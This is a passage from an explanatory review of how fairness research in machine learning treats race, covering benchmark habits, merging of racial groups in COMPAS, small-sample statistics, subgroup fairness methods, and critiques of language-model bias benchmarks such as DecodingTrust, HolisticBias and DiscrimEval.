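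Unlike counts of values, benchmarks help explain why a field came to prize some properties over others. A benchmark is a shared dataset with an agreed score for comparing methods. Researchers have good reasons to use them. Several dataset creators in Scheuerman's sample wanted a common test because their colleagues had been measuring success in too many ways, and others wanted to make results easier to reproduce. But the people who create a benchmark also decide which properties methods are judged on.

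*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) illustrates this with ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images. In its annual competition, programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. It used deep learning, a method that typically needs a lot of data and computing power. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

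Deep learning programs had already won four computer vision competitions in the previous year and a half, but without the same effect on the field. Dotan and Milli think dataset size was an important difference. In 2010 the ImageNet competition had about 1.46 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the better-established competition, had fewer than 20,000. After 2012, more researchers came to believe that larger datasets and more computing power would bring progress, so they increasingly judged methods under those conditions. The computing power behind leading results had doubled about every two years before 2012, but doubled every three to four months afterwards.

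Dotan and Milli call this process self-reinforcing because the success of deep learning spread the evaluation conditions under which deep learning does best. A score based only on accuracy ignores how much data and electricity a method uses, so someone who cared more about privacy or the environment could have ranked the same programs differently. Deep learning's later success in other fields shows that researchers had good reason to back it, but not that accuracy was the only property worth measuring.

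ImageNet also encouraged a belief in generalisability. Many researchers assumed that models with better results on this benchmark would do better on other vision tasks. Simon Kornblith and colleagues examined this assumption in 2019 and noted that nobody had tested it systematically before.

Dotan and Milli argue that even accuracy involves a moral choice, because someone must decide what information a prediction may use. They retell a story about the Black historian John Hope Franklin. At a party he was hosting to celebrate his Presidential Medal of Freedom, a woman handed him her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. All the other Black men present were uniformed attendants, so the statistics supported her guess, but most people would still think it wrong to rely on a racial generalisation here.

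Publishing habits help keep benchmarks in use. Birhane and colleagues report that some reviewers expect a new method to beat every earlier one, and that researchers reuse the same datasets for years or even decades. Fairness researchers who reuse a dataset also reuse its race columns.

### Convention or motive

An objection to all these studies is that researchers may call a method accurate and widely applicable only because papers in the field always do. Jiang and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They found that researchers only occasionally state a value outright, as in "generalizable method", and more often signal it with stock phrases. For example, "propose a technique" counts as a sign of novelty, though almost anyone presenting a new method would write something similar.

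Birhane and colleagues reply that researchers write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers from their own community, so the papers reveal what they think that community values. This is a good answer for disciplinary values, which are the standards of a field rather than the private motives of its members. Even an insincere boast about accuracy is evidence that accuracy impresses reviewers. Conventions can also change the research itself, as when someone runs experiments on three extra datasets only to satisfy reviewers.

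The reply is less helpful for showing that a value caused a particular decision. A paper may praise accuracy in its abstract but compare only two racial groups because the data provider recorded only two. Counting value statements cannot show whether the value or the available data led to that choice.

Scheuerman and colleagues concede that computer vision researchers might not describe their own values as the study does. They consider this a strength, because they are open about their perspective and examine science as a social practice as well as a technical one. Their openness helps readers judge the interpretation, but it does not show that it is correct. Abdu and colleagues relied on published text to study what researchers actually do and disclose, and they acknowledge that interviews might give a different picture of how researchers think about race.

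## How the pursuit of performance reduces the number of racial categories

Abdu and colleagues identify three ways that a concern with performance reduces the number of racial categories in the papers they read. Some algorithms accept only two groups, some calculations take too long with more groups, and small groups give unreliable statistics. They argue that each of these problems leads researchers "toward simpler categorization schemas". Simson and colleagues speculate that a fourth reason is that ranking methods on a benchmark is easier with two groups.

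Of the four reasons, only the fact that small groups give unreliable results leaves researchers with little choice, and it applies to far fewer people than they usually leave out.

### Algorithms that accept only two groups

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compares four fairness methods on five datasets, including Adult and two versions of the COMPAS data. Researchers had often prepared the data differently for each method, which made published results hard to compare, so the team gave every method the same training and test cases.

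Two of the four methods accepted only a two-valued race column, so the team merged everyone outside the privileged group into one category. One of these methods, which Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer published in 2010, illustrates why a designer might start with two groups. It trains a separate model for each group and compares how often the two models give the favourable result. If one group is behind, the program slightly changes the probabilities it has learned to shrink the gap, then retrains both models and repeats. The direction of the correction is obvious when there is only one gap, but with three groups a change that closes one gap can widen another, so the designer would need an extra rule for choosing between them.

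The restriction to two groups comes from the design of particular fairness methods. Another of the four methods, by Michael Feldman and colleagues, works with any number of groups. It alters each feature in the data until its distribution is the same in every group. Simson and colleagues note that some researchers present a method for two groups merely for "notational convenience", and ask these researchers to state whether it works for more.

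Feldman's method accepts race as either the full set of categories or only two, so Friedler and colleagues could use it to test whether merging groups improves performance. They ran it both ways on ten random splits of the data. Accuracy was about the same for most versions of the method, but it was consistently higher with merged groups for the three versions that used a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. The team suspects that the method loses less information when it adjusts the data for a few large groups than for many small ones. The additional columns needed to represent several races may also have made the classifier less accurate.

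This is unusually direct evidence that merging racial groups can raise a performance score, although it concerns one type of classifier within one fairness method. Friedler and colleagues advised researchers who could plausibly prepare a dataset in several ways to report results for more than one, and did not recommend merging groups.

### The cost of checking every group

Computing time is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Abdu and colleagues' example comes from *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), which tested an algorithm that searches for unfairly treated groups. One of the datasets describes 1,994 US communities and is used to predict which have high rates of violent crime. The algorithm looks for the group with the worst disparity using a shortcut that can miss it, so the researchers wanted to check the algorithm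 against an exhaustive search.

They defined each group by putting a weight on the percentage of white residents and another on the percentage of Black residents. A community belonged to the group if

(weight 1 × percentage white) + (weight 2 × percentage Black) ≥ 0,

using suitably scaled percentages. They varied each weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gave 400 groups to check. The dataset has 18 protected attributes related to race. With about 20 possible weights for each, an exhaustive search over all 18 would cover 20¹⁸ groups, or roughly 260,000 billion billion. No computer could finish that search.

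However, Kearns and colleagues used two attributes for this check alone, and their main experiment on the same data protected all 18. Using two attributes also let them draw the disparities as a three-dimensional surface. The limit on computing restricted how thoroughly they could verify their result, but it did not determine the racial schema of the whole study. Each row in this dataset also describes a place rather than a person, so the two percentages are not quite a Black/white schema.

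For an ordinary fairness test, researchers have almost no computational reason to reduce the number of races, because calculating six rates instead of two takes negligible extra time. Computing time grows when researchers combine race with other attributes. Six races, two sexes and three age bands make 36 groups, and each further attribute multiplies the total.

### Small groups and noisy estimates

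A group with very few members is a harder problem, because better software cannot supply the missing people. Suppose a system flags a share p of some group as high risk, and a dataset contains n members of that group. The share flagged in the data will differ from p by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Because of the square root, a group must be four times as large for the error to halve.

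Many researchers use a smaller version of ProPublica's COMPAS file, in which ProPublica's further filters reduce the number of defendants from 7,214 to 6,172. The documentation for Responsibly, a software toolkit for fairness audits, gives the size of each racial group in that version. The table shows how precisely a researcher could estimate the share of each group that COMPAS flags if the true share were 30% in every group.

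| Label | Defendants | Standard error (percentage points) | Where the observed rate would fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 0.8 | 28–32% |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 1.0 | 28–32% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 2.0 | 26–34% |
| Other | 343 | 2.5 | 25–35% |
| Asian | 31 | 8.2 | 14–46% |
| Native American | 11 | 13.8 | 3–57% |

The last two rows are approximate, since the formula works poorly for such small groups, but they show the problem. One more flagged defendant would raise the Native American rate by 9 points. Even if COMPAS treated everyone identically, the rates for Native American and white defendants would differ by about 11 points on average by chance.

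Equalised odds makes small samples a bigger problem because it splits each group by whether people reoffended. A false positive rate covers only people with no new offence, who make up about 55% of the full dataset. If that share held for the 31 Asian defendants, 17 would remain, and the standard error of their false positive rate would be 11 percentage points.

Small samples are therefore a real statistical limit. Simson and colleagues strongly criticise the omission of minorities, but they concede that estimates for small groups can be unstable and that "there is no easy way around this". *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) moved Asian and Native American defendants into the Other category because it had too little data on them. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) did the same. Given the table, this was a defensible choice.

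But both teams kept Hispanic defendants as a separate group, whereas the great majority of COMPAS papers reduce the race column to two groups. The 509 Hispanic defendants are enough to detect a difference of about 4.5 points from white defendants. The 2024 experiment also shows that a group of this size is useful, because the researchers still reported separate results for Black defendants after cutting their number to 200 to make the prediction task harder.

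Dropping Hispanic defendants also discards evidence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found that bias estimates in the COMPAS data were 5% to 9% higher for Hispanic people than for everyone else, after controlling for the other variables. A simple prediction model was right for 88% of non-Hispanic defendants but only 82% of Hispanic ones. In *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*, Hispanic defendants had an average COMPAS score of 3.3 out of 10, and the regression implied that they would have averaged 4.4 if they had been Black with the same recorded characteristics. As early as 2019, the law review article *The Biased Algorithm* focused on Hispanic defendants in its study of a widely used risk assessment tool.

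Instead of dropping or merging very small groups, researchers can publish each group's rate with its range and say that the data are inconclusive. They can also add data from more years or counties, though this takes work and may be impossible with a fixed benchmark. A range as wide as 3% to 57% does not help show that a new method works, so researchers who want a clear result have a reason to leave it out.

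### One gap or fifteen

A study with k racial groups has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is one pair for two groups, 6 for four, and 15 for the six labels in COMPAS. Equalised odds compares two rates for each pair, so the full COMPAS schema produces 30 gaps to report.

Measuring gaps between more racial groups makes it harder to say which method performed better. Suppose one method leaves a Black–white gap of 5 percentage points and a Hispanic–white gap of 10, while another leaves both gaps at 8. The first method has the lower average gap, at 7.5 points against 8, but the second method's largest gap is smaller. Researchers have to decide which summary matters more. If they compared only Black and white people, they would have a single gap to consider and would prefer the first method.

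Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier papers, which is difficult if they prepare the data differently. Simson and colleagues demonstrated this on Bank Marketing, a Portuguese dataset whose protected attributes are age, job and marital status. Nine papers had prepared it in seven different ways. The team trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness, measured as equalised odds. The average correlation between rankings from different versions was 0.75 for performance but only 0.04 for fairness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that ranked among the fairest on one version could therefore rank among the least fair on another.

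That experiment did not involve race, but the lesson probably applies to any protected attribute that researchers recode. A researcher who uses a different racial schema from earlier papers cannot meaningfully compare the new fairness scores with the old ones. Reusing the old schema makes the scores comparable, even if nobody remembers why the first researchers chose it.

Some papers openly cite earlier work as a reason for their choice of data or racial categories. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compares "Caucasian" defendants as the majority race with "African-American" defendants as the minority race, and explains that this follows earlier analyses, although its data contain 5,133 African-American defendants and 3,557 Caucasian defendants. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) criticises the habit of reducing the COMPAS race column to African-American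 and everyone else. It also acknowledges heavy criticism of the dataset, but uses it "only to support comparison against previous works". *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) takes its data and prediction task from a 2017 paper, and its experiment includes only the 6,150 Black and white defendants.

Reusing a file for comparison can also preserve its mistakes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica's COMPAS file wrongly included 998 reoffenders who did not meet the cut-off date, although ProPublica had correctly removed the non-reoffenders who did not meet it. This raised the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. Researchers had been testing fairness methods on the file since 2016, and Barenstein knew of nobody who had pointed out the error before 2019. The error does not affect ProPublica's false positive rates, but it shows how little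 attention researchers paid to how the data had been put together.

A benchmark also needs a disparity large enough for a fairness method to reduce. When the 2024 team cut the number of Black defendants to 200, it also added random errors to their labels, partly to emphasise the bias its method was meant to address. Friedler and colleagues split the ages in a German credit dataset at 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination with that split. In COMPAS, the comparisons that isolate Black defendants produce larger gaps than the white/non-white comparison does, which may be another reason researchers favour them. That would explain the choice of particular groups, but not why there are only two.

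### When merging hides a disparity

The cost of merging depends on whether the system treats the merged groups alike. Suppose a bank's fraud detection system flags 20% of white customers. It also flags 200 of 500 Black customers (40%) and 100 of 1,000 Asian customers (10%). If a researcher merges the last two groups, the rate for non-white customers is

(200 + 100) / (500 + 1,000) = 20%.

The system flags Black customers twice as often as white ones, but the demographic parity difference between white and non-white customers is zero. A method that enforces parity between these two groups would not correct the higher rate for Black customers.

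The result also depends on how many customers of each race the bank has. If it had 500 Asian customers instead of 1,000, the system would flag 250 of 1,000 non-white customers, or 25%, and a 5-point gap would appear even though the system treated each group as before.

Calculating the gaps separately and then averaging them can still hide disparities. Friedler and colleagues report one such average, comparing each group with the privileged one and taking the mean. Here the Black–white gap is +20 points and the Asian–white gap is −10, so the average is +5. The signs show which group the system favours, but they also let opposite disparities cancel out. Ignoring the signs gives an average of 15, which still conceals that one group bears most of the burden.

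A white/non-white comparison correctly shows whether the system flags white people less often than everyone else combined, but it cannot establish that no racial group is worse off.

### Keeping the categories but dropping the unclear cases

Researchers can also pursue accuracy without removing any racial categories. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image generators and similar models. To measure bias in the collection, they labelled the apparent race or ethnicity of the people in it using seven categories: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White.

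To train a classifier, the researchers first searched the captions for words associated with each racial category. They then had three AI models label seven million of the resulting pictures, and kept only those to which all three assigned the same category. They selected 25,000 of these pictures per category, plus 25,000 in which all three models labelled the person's race as unclear. The classifier matched the agreed label for 87.4% of the test pictures. It then labelled nearly 200 million images of people across the whole collection.

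The test pictures had passed through the same filter, so the 87.4% applies only to people on whom three models already agreed. The team also asked two people to label 648 pictures chosen to cover all the predicted categories. The classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was especially high (a kappa of 0.654 between the two people and an average of 0.638 between them and the classifier). Disagreements were common among the White, Hispanic and Middle Eastern categories, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian.

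The filter improved the training labels by removing people whose race was hard to judge. It kept all seven categories, but the classifier learned them mainly from people whom other models could classify easily. Khan and Fu found a similar pattern in face datasets, where labels agreed most for people who fitted the annotators' expectations. When applied to the full collection, the classifier had to assign people who fell between categories to one of the seven or label them unclear. Girrbach and colleagues considered accepting only its more confident labels, but this would have increased the share of people labelled White. The restriction made no difference to their conclusions, so they kept all the labels.

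The paper also acknowledges that its list is inconsistent because it mixes race with ethnicity. It keeps the list to align with earlier work, so comparability influenced even a schema with seven categories.

For *Tracing the Latent Threads*, a 2026 study of how language models represent race, researchers looked for individual components of three models that respond to racial cues, then altered them to see whether the models' answers changed. Their medical data came from a set of 17,281 sentences from clinical notes with five racial categories. The set contained no Pacific Islander patients and only three Native American patients, so the researchers analysed only White, Black and Asian patients.

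The other dataset in *Tracing the Latent Threads* consisted of statements about minority groups. From its 13 target groups, the team formed four racial categories, placing "chinese" under Asian and "mexican" under Latino. Only Black and Asian appear in both parts of the study. In the statements, the team found components associated with Native Americans that also responded to words about colonisation, but it could not test whether they affect medical answers about Native American patients because it had only three such patients. The available data, rather than a preference for simplicity, therefore removed a category.

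### Methods designed for many groups

Computer scientists have also developed methods that make it unnecessary to reduce race to two groups. Kearns and colleagues begin from a problem they call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a population is divided equally into blue men, blue women, green men and green women, and a system flags every blue man and every green woman as high risk, and nobody else. If everyone is actually low risk, the false positive rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people. Testing one attribute at a time therefore finds no disparity, even though the rate is 100% for blue men and zero for blue women.

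Rich subgroup fairness addresses this by setting a limit for every group that researchers can define from the protected attributes with a chosen type of rule. For each group, the method calculates

(share of the population who are in the group and have outcome 0) × |overall false positive rate − the group's false positive rate|.

The result must not exceed a small number, γ, for any group. The algorithm enforces this limit through a contest between two procedures, the learner and the auditor. The learner produces a model that balances accuracy against unfairness to the groups identified so far. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation and adds it to those groups. They repeat this for many rounds, and the final system combines the learner's models.

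On the crime data, the algorithm reduced the largest violation from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, this shrinks a 26-point gap to less than 5 points. The exhaustive search over 400 groups supported the result, with 61% of the groups having violations above 0.02 before any correction and none exceeding 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds. A simpler method that considered each attribute separately left larger violations on three of the four datasets, so gerrymandering does occur in practice. However, the team measured all of this on the training data, and on Adult the algorithm had still not settled after about 180,000 rounds.

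The formula multiplies each gap by the group's share of the data, which stops the algorithm from fitting random variation in very small groups but also gives those groups little weight. Native Americans make up 11 of the 6,172 defendants in the filtered COMPAS data, or 0.0018 of the total. Since a gap cannot be larger than 1, their violation cannot exceed 0.0018. A system could wrongly flag every one of them and still satisfy the limit of 0.0028.

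Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently, applies a similar idea to predicted probabilities. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, 30 out of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 30% reoffend. But those 100 people might consist of 50 from one group, of whom 20 reoffend, and 50 from another, of whom 10 do. The score is then too low for the first group, whose rate is 40%, and too high for the second, whose rate is 20%. Multicalibration requires the scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups such as Hispanic people and women under 25. The algorithm finds a group and a score where predictions differ from outcomes, moves those predictions towards the observed rate, and repeats until no large difference remains. The algorithm still needs enough people in each group to estimate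 that rate.

A simpler option is to report the worst-group gap, the largest difference between any two groups. In the bank example, this would be the 30-point gap between Black and Asian customers, which averaging could not hide. Unlike rich subgroup fairness, this measure gives every group equal importance, so a very small group can determine the result by chance. On the COMPAS data, the 11 Native American defendants alone would typically produce a gap of around 11 points even if the system treated every group the same. Researchers would therefore need to publish the uncertainty along with the gap, or set a minimum group size and say which groups fall below it.

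These methods remove much of the technical case for using only two groups. A study that used them could keep Hispanic defendants separate, and it would detect the disparity that merging conceals in the bank example. But all of these methods rely on the categories already recorded in the data. Kearns and colleagues define a group as a function of the protected attributes, so the auditor can find only groups that those attributes distinguish. It cannot search COMPAS for multiracial defendants, because nobody recorded them as such. It also cannot determine whether "Hispanic" came from a defendant's own answer or an officer's impression. Hanna and colleagues' objection to treating race as a fixed attribute applies equally whether an algorithm checks two subgroups or thousands.

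Searching through more combinations can produce groups with no social meaning. For example, a rule that weights 18 percentages may pick out a set of communities that nobody would recognise as a racial group. Kearns and colleagues see some reason to keep the rules that define groups simple, so that people can understand what the groups represent.

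## How the pursuit of generalisability makes race interchangeable with other attributes

Methods that check many groups can include more racial categories, but they work just as well on ages or job titles. Computer scientists usually consider this a strength, since one method can serve many purposes. Abdu and colleagues argue that it also affects how the field treats race, because researchers often make race abstract so that their frameworks apply elsewhere.

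### From race to any attribute

In a typical methods paper, the researcher opens with an example of racial discrimination, such as a lender that rejects qualified Black applicants. The researcher then defines a variable A that divides people into groups, gives race as an example, and proves that a method limits the gap between the groups whatever A represents. Anyone using the method supplies a column of data as A, so race becomes one option among many, and the researcher never has to decide what the racial groups are.

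Angelina Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, gives a typical wording: "A represents the protected attribute (e.g., race or gender)". Wang also notes that two broad surveys of the field classify fairness methods in several ways, such as by the stage of training they intervene in, but never by the attribute they address.

When a proof uses no facts about race, there is a good mathematical reason to state the theorem for attributes in general, because restricting it to race would only make it weaker. But such a proof also contains nothing about racial discrimination, which is a problem when someone presents the result as a remedy for it.

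The evidence that papers treat race abstractly is stronger than the evidence that they do so for the sake of generalisability. Of the 60 papers Abdu and colleagues reviewed, 12 (20%) leave race entirely abstract and 12 express generalisability as a value. But the analysis compares values with conceptualisations of race, not with schemas, so it does not show whether these are the same 12 papers. Contextuality also appears in 20% of the papers.

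### What "sensitive" leaves out

Calling A a "sensitive attribute" makes it easier to swap one attribute for another. In privacy research, the term refers to information that people may not want to disclose. Wang cites work from the 1980s on randomised response, a survey technique that lets a researcher estimate, for example, how many people have used illegal drugs without learning whether any particular person has. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of respondents say yes, about 50% of all respondents said it because their coin landed heads. The remaining 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about one person in five has used drugs.

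In this setting, the harm comes from revealing a person's attribute, so the remedy is to conceal it. Discrimination is a different harm, in which someone treats one group worse than another. If the worry is disclosure, a white person's race is as sensitive as a Black person's, so the word "sensitive" does not indicate which group is at a disadvantage or help a researcher decide where to draw the line between groups. It can also suggest the wrong remedy, since a bank that deletes records of its customers' race to protect their privacy can no longer check for racial gaps.

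Wang distinguishes four terms that fairness researchers often use interchangeably. Demographic attributes describe a population and can include hobbies. Protected attributes depend on the law of a particular country and field, such as housing or employment. Sensitive attributes include private data such as genetic information and, under European data protection law, trade union membership. Social attributes are socially constructed. Race fits all four descriptions, which may be why so few people notice when researchers switch between them. Wang accepts loose wording when a measure works for any group, but asks for precision when a study concerns law or privacy.

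Abdu and colleagues found that papers describing race as sensitive often express values related to performance. Papers that emphasise justice rarely use the term and more often describe race as a matter of social status. This pattern links "sensitive" to performance, a computer-science value, but not to generalisability. It may simply reflect who wrote the papers, since people trained in theoretical computer science would know the term from privacy research.

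### Moving a method from one setting to another

The best-known criticism of this kind of generality is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which its five researchers present as a critique of their own field's general approach. One of them, Sorelle Friedler, also led the comparison of fairness methods described earlier. The paper begins with abstraction, which computer science students learn about on their first day. Abstraction means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, while ignoring how it works inside and where the inputs come from.

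They argue that programmers learn to admire portable code, which others can reuse elsewhere. Machine learning encourages this because it sorts problems by the type of prediction. Whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether a job applicant will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no predictions, so the same program can handle all three. Fairness researchers then add a definition of fairness as another reusable part.

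Selbst and colleagues call the resulting mistake the Portability Trap. A tool designed for one social setting can mislead or harm people in another. For example, a false positive in a program that screens CVs leads to an unnecessary interview, whereas a false positive in a court's risk assessment can keep someone in jail. A fairness measure that suits one of these settings may therefore not suit the other. A tool may not even transfer between courts. Its designers might guarantee a small racial gap if judges follow its recommendations, but that guarantee does not hold in a court where judges often overrule the tool.

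To explain why this happens, they draw on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. The equipment depended on habits and institutions that existed in France but not in the villages.

Computer scientists have techniques for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues consider them too limited. These techniques represent a new setting as a change in the statistical pattern of features and outcomes. They could adjust for a county with more young defendants, for instance, but could not detect that officers there use "Hispanic" for people whom officers elsewhere record as white.

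Turning a legal idea into a reusable formula can leave out important parts of it, as happened with the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under this rule, regulators look more closely at a hiring test if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%. Fairness researchers turned this ratio into a measure called "disparate impact". But in law, the ratio only starts an inquiry into whether the test relates to the job and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) connects this mistake with the Portability Trap, as a case of taking an abstraction from one context and using it in another.

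Selbst and colleagues support their argument with examples and theory, but do not measure how often portable methods fail. They also focus mainly on moving a method between settings, such as from hiring to courts. Wang asks what happens when researchers keep the setting but replace race with gender.

### Where race and gender differ

Wang refers to race and gender as "identity axes" and to the categories within them, such as Black people or women, as "groups". The table summarises some differences between race and gender that Wang considers important for fairness research in the United States.

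| | Race | Gender | Consequence for a fairness method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test when government uses the attribute | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Courts may allow a correction for gender but not for race |
| Contact between groups | Often segregated | Closely intertwined lives | Local populations differ far more by race than by gender |
| People outside the two usual groups | 11% of Americans | 1–2% of Americans | A two-group schema omits more people |
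| Position of those people | Multiracial people share characteristics with several groups | Non-binary people are, by definition, distinct from men and women | Counting someone in two groups can be informative for race but harmful for gender |
| Change over time | Usually stable, but dependent on context | Can change unpredictably | Old records contain different kinds of error |

The legal difference affects any method that uses a separate cut-off score for each group. To justify using race, a US government body must show a "compelling" interest and a narrowly tailored policy. To justify using gender, it needs to show only an "important" interest and a policy substantially related to that interest. The laws for private employers also vary by attribute. The Equal Pay Act covers gender but not race and requires a comparison of substantially similar jobs. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers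 both and has no such requirement. A researcher who measures a pay gap for use in a legal claim may therefore have to compare different sets of workers for race and for gender.

Because of segregation, researchers need different baselines for race in different places. For gender, an even split between men and women is a common, if imperfect, assumption almost anywhere. But American Indian and Alaska Native people make up about 3% of the US population and 22% of Alaska's, so an Alaskan employer whose workforce matched the national figure would employ far too few of them. Segregation also helps researchers estimate a person's race from a surname and an address, whereas an address is little help in estimating gender.

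The 11% in the table depends heavily on the schema. Hispanic people alone make up more than 11% of Americans, so many of them must have been classified as Black or white. If Hispanic were a separate category, as it is in the COMPAS data, a Black/white comparison would omit a much larger share.

Wang concludes only that anyone who applies a method designed for one axis to another should explicitly justify doing so, with reference to the setting. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, for instance, Wang suggests checking that it treats students the same whatever their gender. For race, treating everyone identically may not be the right goal, because research has found that word problems suited to students' culture and language can help them learn.

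Some evidence suggests that group-specific methods also work better. Wang cites studies in which programs designed to detect hate speech against particular groups outperformed generic ones. This makes sense, since people insult different groups in different ways. Pursuing generalisability can therefore conflict with pursuing performance.

### Benchmarks built by multiplication

Wang's clearest examples are tests of language models that combine every group with every sentence. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes 16 stereotypes, each worded in three ways, and 24 groups. Inserting every group into every sentence gives

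16 × 3 × 24 = 1,152 prompts.

One stereotype holds that women should not work in science and engineering. The benchmark therefore also tests whether models agree that Asians should not, although the usual stereotype of Asians is the opposite. Wang calls this absurd and sees it as typical of a field that puts scale before context.

The criticism is partly unfair, because some of the extra sentences serve as a control. The researchers divided the groups into 12 that the chosen stereotypes target and 12 for comparison, and noted that every group faces stereotypes of some kind. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4 never agreed that homosexuals have HIV, but agreed 17% of the time about women and 35% about men. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained the model to be especially careful about certain groups. They could not have noticed this difference if they had tested only the groups that each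 stereotype targets.

Averaging over all the prompts is harder to defend, yet *DecodingTrust* describes the probability of agreement over all samples as the degree of bias. Suppose a stereotype concerns 2 of the 24 groups. A model that always endorses it for those two groups and never for the others averages 2/24, or about 8%. A model that endorses it 10% of the time for every group scores as more biased, even though it singles out no group. *DecodingTrust* also reports results for each group separately, which avoids this problem.

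In *I'm sorry to hear that*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) used the same technique on a larger scale. Their benchmark, HolisticBias, has 594 American English terms for people, covering 13 axes, and 26 sentence templates. Combining these would give only 15,444 sentences, but the researchers also varied the noun, as in "Catholic grandmother", which brought the total to 459,758. One of the earlier benchmarks they compare it with had 3,016. Wang objects that such multiplication artificially inflates a benchmark's size. Most of the sentences differ from many others by a single word, so they are not 459,758 independent pieces of evidence.

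*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024) goes further, combining 400 names, 730 descriptions and three templates to produce 876,000 sentences about 40 groups. Using every combination is easier to justify here, because the researchers wanted to discover which descriptions a model associates with which names, and a list of known stereotypes would have limited what they could find.

An Indian benchmark, *FairI Tales* (2025), offers a compromise. To test for general bias, it pairs identities only within the same axis, such as one religion with another or one caste with another. To test for a stereotype, it compares the group that the stereotype targets with ten randomly chosen groups to which the stereotype does not apply. This provides a control without treating every sentence as a stereotype about every group.

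### Five American races in DiscrimEval

Reusing a benchmark can also spread its racial schema. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) introduced DiscrimEval to test Anthropic's Claude 2.0. It contains 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" always benefits the person described. Combining nine ages, three genders and five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American) gives 135 personas, and therefore 9,450 questions.

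The team said it chose age, race and gender because they are important protected categories in US law, and that others could easily extend the method to other characteristics. With a 60-year-old white man as the baseline, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and to disfavour older people.

Wang objects to how the ages are grouped and to which decisions are included. The ages run in steps of ten from 20 to 100, and the results compare people over and under 60, whereas the main US law on age discrimination in employment protects people over 40. The 70 decisions include whether to go on a date with someone. Most people would object to a lender that considered a customer's gender, but not to a person who considered gender when choosing whom to date. An average over all the decisions therefore mixes wrongful discrimination with ordinary preferences.

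*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning et al., 2025) reused DiscrimEval to test whether compressing a model makes it less fair. The researchers worked in Bulgaria, China, Israel and Germany, and some of their models came from the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek, but the 135 personas and the five races stayed the same. They ignored age and used the same formula to calculate one number for gender and one for race. For each decision, they averaged the probability of "yes" within each group and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. They then averaged these differences over the 70 decisions.

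Using one formula for both axes creates a small statistical problem. Random variation tends to produce a wider range among five groups than among three, so a higher score for race than for gender does not necessarily mean that a model discriminates more by race. The formula is safer for the team's main purpose of comparing the same axis before and after compression.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also used DiscrimEvalGen, a version by Elisabeth Kirsten and colleagues in which the model must choose which group should receive a benefit or decline to answer. It offers the same five races. Neither version includes multiracial people, so everyone who reuses these tests leaves out that group too.

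### American categories in other countries

Using American categories abroad can be appropriate, since a Chinese model may have American users and a test in English may reasonably refer to American groups. But Wang cites a review in which 84% of the FAccT papers analysed used participants from Western countries, and 63% used only participants from the United States. Researchers can therefore easily mistake habits formed on American data for universal ones.

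*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) extends such categories to many languages by translating 118 terms from the American English list in HolisticBias. It selected 44 terms because they had produced the most toxic translations in earlier work, 45 because translation systems handled them inconsistently, and the other 29 at random. These criteria are sensible for testing translation software, but they do not identify the groups that face discrimination where each language is spoken.

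*AfriStereo* (2025) took the opposite approach and asked survey participants to write down stereotypes they knew. One listed stereotypes about Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo people, three of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. All three would normally count as Black in an American schema, so a Black/white comparison could not detect a model that favoured one of them over another. *FairI Tales* similarly uses caste and religion for India.

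Racial categories can also obscure a minority group when researchers use them in another country. Simson and colleagues note that the US government classifies people from the Middle East and North Africa as white. A French researcher who adopted that rule would group people of Algerian descent with the white majority and miss any discrimination between the two.

Simson and colleagues also compared eight human rights documents and bodies of anti-discrimination law from around the world, and all eight name race or racial origin. Race is thus a nearly universal category in law, but the groups within it vary from place to place. A researcher who writes "let A be race" has yet to specify those groups, which requires local knowledge.

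### When a general finding fails to generalise

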